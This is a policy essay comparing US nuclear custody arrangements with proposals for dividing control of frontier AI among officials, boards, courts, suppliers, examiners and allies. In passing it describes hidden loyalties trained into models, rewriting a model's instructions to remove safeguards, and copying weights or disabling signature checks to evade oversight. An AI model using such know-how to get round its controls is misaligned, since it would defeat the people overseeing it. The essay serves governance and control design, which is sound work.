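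The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation, whereas most joint committees of Congress can only study a subject. It also had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear matters in both chambers. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant telling it about plans as well as completed actions. Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon in 1954. In 1958, Congress gave itself 60 days to block any agreement to share military nuclear technology with an ally.

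Even so, nobody told the committee promptly about one of the most important changes in custody. In January 1960 the American general who commanded NATO's forces decided to put complete nuclear weapons on allied aircraft and missiles kept on alert, and the order took effect in July. The committee's members found out how the system worked by going to Europe and inspecting it.

The act prohibited foreign governments from possessing American weapons. The Pentagon said the weapons remained in American "custody", a word not in the act, because an ally would have to use force to take one from the American custodian. The committee thought this arrangement came close to joint possession. In a report in early 1961, it accused the defence and state departments of failing to comply with the intent of the act and recommended coded locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

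This oversight worked very well, and it depended on members having clearances, technical staff and the right to visit the sites. The committee would have known much less if it had waited for the Pentagon's reports.

But the committee also liked the technology it oversaw. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy, and critics accused it of becoming a promoter of the nuclear industry. It worked largely in secret, and no other committee had the authority to challenge it. The commission had the same conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them, so Congress broke it up in 1975 and gave regulation to a separate agency.

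Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The energy secretary must still keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed" under the US Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*. Several committees now share the work, which makes it harder for an industry to win over all its overseers, but none of them knows the subject as well as the old committee did. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed a similar joint committee for intelligence, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), neither chamber included one in its intelligence reform bill.

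### Coded locks and a division of labour

In 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Soldiers can guard, move and maintain the weapon for years without being able to set it off. The Navy's submarine missiles had no such locks for decades, partly because commanders feared that a code might not reach the submarines in a war.

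Locks survived the pressure that defeated civilian custodians because they caused much less delay. Headquarters can send the code with the order, so nobody has to carry a core across an ocean or find a civilian with a key. Locks also protect against more people, since a thief or a rebellious garrison may overpower a custodian but would still lack the code. However, they do not protect against whoever controls the codes.

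Making the weapons also remains separate from holding them. The 1967 agreement left the commission responsible for checking the weapons' quality, replacing worn parts and carrying out major modifications. The Energy Department now does this work, while the Defense Department holds and deploys the weapons. This separates the military units that can launch a warhead from the laboratories that can redesign it. The arrangement has lasted much longer than civilian custody, probably because the military doesn't have to wait for the Energy Department when ordered to fire.

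### The authority that stayed with the president

None of these arrangements divided the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Truman had only loosely approved the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the secretary of war had formally approved the strike order. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. He told his cabinet that he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

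*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical guide from The President and the Bomb, traces the modern rule to that order. Civilian custody reinforced the rule, because the military couldn't use bombs it didn't have, but who held the bombs and who could order their use were separate questions. In May 1948 the secretary of the army was still asking whether the joint chiefs could authorise an attack themselves. The National Security Council stated in a paper that September that the decision belonged to the president. The White House said in 1950 that this was the law, but it wasn't in any statute.

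Under a secret wartime agreement, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against anyone else, until the two governments cancelled the agreement in January 1948. Britain later obtained a narrower promise that American aircraft would not launch nuclear attacks from British bases without its permission. In 1953 it asked for a say over attacks from bases elsewhere, where it had less leverage, and the United States refused.

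Later presidents shared their authority over nuclear weapons only with subordinates. In 1956 Eisenhower gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons for the air defence of the United States, so that commanders would not lose time asking. The defence secretary has never had a veto over the president's decision. An aide follows the president with the equipment needed to order a launch from anywhere in the world. Gibbons notes that in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision.

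Time pressure is a reasonable argument for the president's sole authority when missiles are already on their way. It is much weaker when the president is considering a first strike, since there may be hours or days to consult someone else. The bill now before Congress would limit only first use. The 1946 act could have required a second person's consent before a first strike, while civilians still held every bomb, but the lawmakers who wrote it were worried about generals.

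## Dividing control of frontier AI among branches of government and outside bodies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided custody of the bomb but left the decision to use it to one person. A frontier AI system involves more decisions that could be divided, because people continually retrain it, instruct it and find new uses for it.

### Five powers over a model

Control of a frontier AI model can be divided into five powers. The first is to train the model, and whoever does this decides what it is able to do and can hide a loyalty in it. The second is to change its instructions, the standing text that tells a finished model how to behave, which can remove some of its safeguards in minutes without any training. The third is to deploy the model for a purpose, such as searching intercepted phone calls. The fourth is to read the logs, which record what people asked the model and what it did,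 and the fifth is to stop the model.

The powers to train a model, deploy it and read its logs don't all need the same keyholders. Large training runs are rare enough for a committee to spend weeks on each one. Deployment raises legal questions that a judge may answer better than an engineer. Someone who reads the logs doesn't need permission to run the model, and should never be able to edit the logs.

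Engineers can enforce some of this with cryptography. They can encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of two keyholders gets one point on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one keyholder alone learns nothing about the key. More complicated curves allow other rules, such as letting any three of five keyholders recover the key.

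A split key controls who can start the system, but gives much less control over how it is used afterwards. Someone has to decrypt the model to run it, and an administrator with enough control over the chips may then be able to copy it or put it to other uses. Dividing control over uses as well would require the computers to refuse certain types of request unless they carried a second person's signature, and no single administrator could be able to switch that check off.

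A frontier model should be easier to stop than to start. If running it requires three consents, and any one keyholder can halt it alone when worried, a rogue leader has to win over every keyholder to keep using it.

### Sign-off by several leaders

Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve a superintelligence project's major decisions, and propose mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that nobody can use the system unchecked. The analogy suits that purpose poorly because a president can order a nuclear launch alone, so requiring approval from several leaders would go well beyond the precedent.

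Dividing control among several leaders would work well against an agency head or a general acting without the president. It would be weak against a president if those leaders were all cabinet members. On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused and left office, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, after a delay of a few hours.

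The refusals still mattered, because the public heard about them that night. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. In a classified project, a refusal might never become public. A statute could partly address this by requiring the project to report every refusal to the congressional intelligence committees within a day.

Harris and Harris say it isn't obvious whether the government should nationalise the labs or put them on contract. The choice of agency also matters. If the Pentagon owned the project, the main user of the system would also be its custodian. The Energy Department has less use for a model that fights wars or reads intercepted messages, and it already builds nuclear weapons that the Pentagon deploys. Giving it custody would protect against a rogue commander, but not against a president, who can dismiss the secretaries of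 both departments.

### A board with power to say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that, if the government centralises AI development, Congress should give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the main decisions, particularly training a new model or expanding what an existing one has permission to do. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

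The project would stop at formal checkpoints, where its staff would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. At each one, a monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

The board needs to hear about problems early, so the technical teams would report to it at regular intervals, such as every quarter; after each set increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing; and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. The abilities that trigger a report should be well short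 of those that trigger a pause, so that the board has time to think.

For emergencies, the paper points to CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision would also have a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaint, and a representative could argue their case to keep them anonymous.

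This is the most complete plan for the internal workings of a government project, but it is mainly designed to prevent accidents. It assigns a separate division to prepare for an internal power grab, but the board votes on new models and new permissions, so an official who misuses a model within its existing permissions may never need the board's approval. A board that refuses a president must also be able to stay in place afterward, which is harder under American law than it was when the paper came out in September 2025.

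### Why Congress can't hold an operating key

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot use the simplest check on a president, which would be to require a congressional committee's consent before each dangerous use of frontier AI. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the executive branch had decided to let him stay. The House overturned that decision under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Supreme Court struck down the provision, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it.

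A law that gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a key to an AI system would almost certainly fail for the same reason. *Chadha* also weakened nuclear oversight. The 1958 law on sharing military nuclear technology had let the two chambers block an agreement without the president's signature. Congress later rewrote the law so that the president can veto a measure blocking an agreement, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

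Congress also can't give control of a frontier model to an official it controls. A 1985 law told the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to work out spending cuts that the president then had to make. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that this was executive work, which an officer removable by Congress may not do. GAO could audit an AI project's logs, but the comptroller general couldn't decide whether the model runs.

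Congress keeps some powerful tools. It can prohibit a use in advance, fund a project for only one year at a time, and require 30 days' notice before the model is used for a new kind of task. If it objects during those 30 days, though, it can stop the task only by passing a new law or fighting over funding.

### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

The usual answer to this problem used to be an independent commission, whose members had fixed terms set by Congress and could be removed by the president only for good cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling six to three that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that he dismissed her in March 2025. The only reason she was given was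 that her service didn't fit the administration's priorities, though the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office".

It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that the independent agencies had relied on. Schonfeld (2026), in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*, expected the ruling to affect roughly two dozen of these agencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling left a president "with far greater power than ever before".

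The governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, are an exception, as the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026) also reports. Congress could try to model an AI board on the Federal Reserve. But in a May 2025 order, the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks, and a new board with a key to a military AI system would have trouble claiming to belong to that tradition.

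Inspectors general had less protection. In January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law in dismissing the eight who had sued. She didn't reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

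A board whose members the president can replace may still be worth having, depending on what happens when seats are empty. In late January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines surveillance programmes. The board no longer had enough members to open new investigations, while the agencies it watched carried on as before. For AI, Congress could instead require a vote of the full board before any new training run or permission is valid. Dismissing members would then halt new runs and permissions, at least until the Senate confirmed replacements. The statute would have to exclude temporary appointees, or the president could fill the seats immediately.

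Federal judges are much harder to remove, because they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and convicts them. They already approve searches and wiretaps, so a statute could require a judge's order before anyone uses a model to search the communications of people in the United States. A judge couldn't sensibly approve a training run, because that decision is a matter of policy and involves no legal case.

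### Several suppliers and equal access

If the government does centralise AI development, researchers at Forethought who study coups want the plans to include safeguards against one from the start. These include checking models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several providers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to seize power. The researchers also want models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks.

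Automation removes officers and engineers who might have refused illegal orders. A model that refuses such orders could restore some of that check, but only while nobody can secretly change the model. If the person giving the order can also rewrite the model's instructions or have it retrained, the refusal may last only a few hours. This is a strong reason to keep the power to change a model away from the people who use it.

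If the government buys from several suppliers, each lab trains its own model and the government decides which to use for each task. A chief executive who secretly built a loyalty into one model wouldn't control the others, and the government could use each model to check the others' work. The arrangement protects much less against misconduct by the government itself, because an official turned down by one lab can go to another. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted broader ones or soon did. Having several suppliers would restrain officials only if the same legal limits applied to every supplier.

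Another idea is to give Congress, the courts and inspectors general AI as capable as the executive's. They would need it to search the comprehensive logs that Forethought proposes, because an agency running thousands of copies of a model would produce far more text in a day than a committee's staff could read in a year. Their AI should come from a different company than the executive's, since a model with a hidden loyalty might leave out evidence against whoever it serves.

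Equal access to frontier AI helps overseers find and prove misuse, but it gives no one a veto. To act on what they find, overseers still need the courts, the budget process or an election. Congress would also need staff who could judge whether its own model's answers were right, and it has had no large technical staff of this kind since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

### Leaving the models with the companies

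The government could also leave the weights, staff and decisions with the labs, and send in inspectors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper in circulation by mid-November, proposes this approach, modeled on the oversight of banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading company, with full access to its facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protected the models from theft and misuse. The examiners would stay out of business decisions and content moderation.

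Under the framework, companies would face civil liability and penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. But the document is short and does not specify who appoints the examiners, whom they report to, or whether they can halt a model.

The most detailed picture of such a system is a piece of fiction. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, the advocacy group imagines a year at a lab called Unicorn AI after Congress has passed its plan. Ten to twelve resident examiners see test results, internal safety reports and records of who warned whom. They don't approve the research agenda. The system works like this when Unicorn finishes a new model:

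1. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it wants its own staff to start using the model.
2. Specialists from a national laboratory get 30 days to test a version without its safeguards, in an isolated environment that the government controls.
3. They find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's tests had suggested, and that it has crossed a threshold in Unicorn's own published safety rules.
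4. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan to fix the problem.
5. Staff can't use the model in the meantime, because Unicorn's rules require further safeguards at that threshold.

If the testers find nothing in 30 days, the company can go ahead. The government also has an emergency power for imminent and severe harm, which it should almost never need.

This would close a large gap in the June executive order, because officials would see models that a lab never meant to release. It would also give lab staff someone on site to talk to. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of speaking to the government. However, the scenario has its fictional examiners read safety records but not what executives ask the model to do. A chief executive could wait for approval and then use the model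 against rivals without the examiners knowing, unless they also got the logs.

Bank supervision is a precedent for outside oversight of frontier AI, but it also shows how such oversight can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had seen problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Examiners who spend years at a company learn a great deal about it, but they may also come to accept its excuses.

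Inspectors also depend on whoever employs them. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the government's AI testing centre sits inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. In September, senators were discussing whether to let that secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. Both powers would help against a reckless lab, but they would also give the administration another way to threaten a lab it disliked. A company should therefore be able to challenge such an order in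 court within days.

Private auditors can make inspection less dependent on the president, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues. The paper starts from the problem that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether a developer's safety and security claims are true. But an auditor whom a lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the plan behind the Unicorn story, keeps the main checking with the government and adds accredited private verifiers. Developers choose some of them, but in the final phase the government assigns one for each type of risk. This reduces the auditor's incentive to please the lab but gives officials more influence over the auditor.

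### A key in another country

Allies could be the most independent keyholders, because an American president can't dismiss a British prime minister or a Japanese judge. The American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963 are a partial precedent, since they needed both a British and an American key. In an AI project, partner governments could each hold a share of the key that decrypts the weights, or receive a copy of the logs. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, which is a small step toward sharing control with allies.

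An ally's veto would have little force if the computers and the engineers were all in the United States. American officials could copy the weights the next time the system was running lawfully, then run the copy without the ally's consent. To strengthen the veto, the partners could place part of the hardware abroad and agree that neither site would hold a complete model. That would slow the system down and create a new target for spies and missiles.

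A treaty wouldn't settle the matter either, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. Allies also bring their own insiders. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission. And an ally would have good reason to object if the model were about to attack its banks, but less reason to risk the alliance over surveillance of Americans.

### An order to spy on critics

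Suppose a senior White House official wants to know who is organising protests against the president. Without court approval, he orders officials to have a model read the private messages of 2,000 journalists, lawyers and activists in the United States and pick out the most influential people. The government has already collected 50,000 messages from each person, or 100 million in all. At 50 tokens per message (tokens are the word fragments that models read), that is 5 billion tokens. A thousand copies of the model, each reading 5,000 tokens a second, would read them all in about 17 minutes.

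When several leaders must sign off, the computers won't start the job until, say, the attorney general, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence have all signed. They learn of the order before anything happens, and any one of them can refuse within minutes. If the official who gave the order is acting alone, a refusal stops it. If the president supports that official, the White House can dismiss whoever refused and have an acting replacement sign the same evening. Congress may learn of this quickly if the law requires a report of the refusal, but otherwise perhaps not until years later.

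In the centralised project with a board, the board can protect the 2,000 people only if the model's permissions were written narrowly enough beforehand. If they already cover intercepted messages in general, the order needs no vote, and the board has no reason to hear of it before the job is over. An engineer might object through the dissent channel, but even if that channel were as fast as CRITIC, the board might still not learn of the order until the model had finished, though in time to stop the next one. If the permissions exclude people inside the United States, the official has to ask the board first, and it can refuse.

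Now suppose the company keeps the weights and federal examiners work in its offices. The company may be able to block the request at once if it runs the model in its own data centre and can see what the customer is asking. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts in the classified work that led to their dispute, and a company probably couldn't see the prompts for a secret surveillance job either. The examiners might also miss it, since they are there to check the company's safeguards and the customer is their employer. If the company finds out and refuses, the official can try another supplier, and the government can blacklist the first one.

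Requiring a court's signature would improve all three designs. The software would reject any search of an American's messages without a valid order from a judge, so the official would have to persuade someone the president can't dismiss. In an emergency, existing surveillance law lets the attorney general start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. In that time, the model could repeat the 17-minute job almost 600 times. For AI searches, the emergency exception should last hours, and the judge should be able to order officials to destroy the results.

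Someone with enough control over the machines could still remove the signature check, but they would need engineers as well as a compliant official. Removing it would also leave traces if the logs went straight to a body outside the executive branch.

### Delay, deadlock, collusion and extra insiders

Concern about delay did the most to end civilian custody of nuclear weapons, and it would be just as serious for a model that defends networks against attacks lasting seconds. The best reply is to match the procedure to the decision. Keyholders can approve routine defence in advance and let operators carry it out, while a new training run waits for the board's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses delay with its 30-day limit on testing, but a 45-day notice period for each new internal model is still a serious disadvantage if rival labs abroad don't have one. Hastings-Woodhouse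 replies that winning the race may not be worth much if nobody can control the result, and wants the project to keep the option of giving up speed.

The risk of deadlock depends on how many keyholders must agree. In an invented example, three keyholders decide independently, and each wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests and wrongly approves 10% of abusive ones.

| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Abusive requests approved |
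|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 14.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree stops more abuse and blocks fewer legitimate requests than relying on one keyholder, and it still works if one of the three is ill, missing or stubborn. Requiring all three to agree stops nearly all abuse but would block one legitimate request in seven. It makes sense for the few irreversible decisions, such as handing control of weapons to a new model. If any keyholder can halt the system alone, an insider working for a foreign state could shut the model down during a war. A halt by one person could therefore expire after, say, 24 hours unless a second keyholder confirms it.

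These figures assume independence, so three cabinet members chosen by the same president would count as little more than one keyholder. The remedy is to draw keyholders from institutions that hire and dismiss people differently, such as a court, a company and an executive agency. The keyholders could still collude, particularly in a national emergency, when refusing looks unpatriotic. Collusion would be riskier if other people read the logs and could act on what they found.

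Every extra keyholder also brings staff, some of whom could become thieves. Most keyholders don't need the weights, which reduces this risk. A judge can approve a search without being able to run the model, and a congressional auditor can read logs on a separate system. Examiners are a harder case: with 12 companies under the regime and 10 to 12 residents at each, as in the Unicorn story, there would be 120 to 144 new people with deep knowledge of the labs. The visiting specialists would be an even better target for spies, since each would test versions of every leading model with the safeguards removed. They should work in pairs on the lab's premises and never take a copy away.

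The designs aren't exclusive, and most of them cover a gap in another. The table gives the likely result of each on its own.

| Design | Who holds which power | If a keyholder refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several executive leaders sign off | The project trains and changes the model; leaders jointly approve its uses | The use stops until the president replaces the person | All the keyholders answer to the president |
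| Board with authority from Congress | The board approves training and new permissions; staff or leaders can pause the project | The project must stop, unless the president replaces the board | Misuse within existing permissions needs no vote |
| Several competing suppliers | Each lab trains and changes its own model; the government chooses uses | The government goes to another lab | Weak against officials unless one law binds every lab |
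| Equal access for watchdogs | The executive runs its models; Congress, courts and inspectors general search the logs | They have no veto, and must sue, cut funds or publish | Often acts after the harm |
| Court approval of searches | A judge approves uses against people in the country; others hold the remaining powers | The search is illegal and the software blocks it | Doesn't cover training or most military uses |
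| Company custody with resident examiners | The company trains, changes and runs the model; examiners inspect it | The company can refuse a customer; examiners need a legal power to halt a model | Examiners may miss misuse by executives or by their own government |
| Allied partnership | Partners share the key, the logs or the hardware | The system stops only if it can't run without the partner | The host country can seize what is on its soil |
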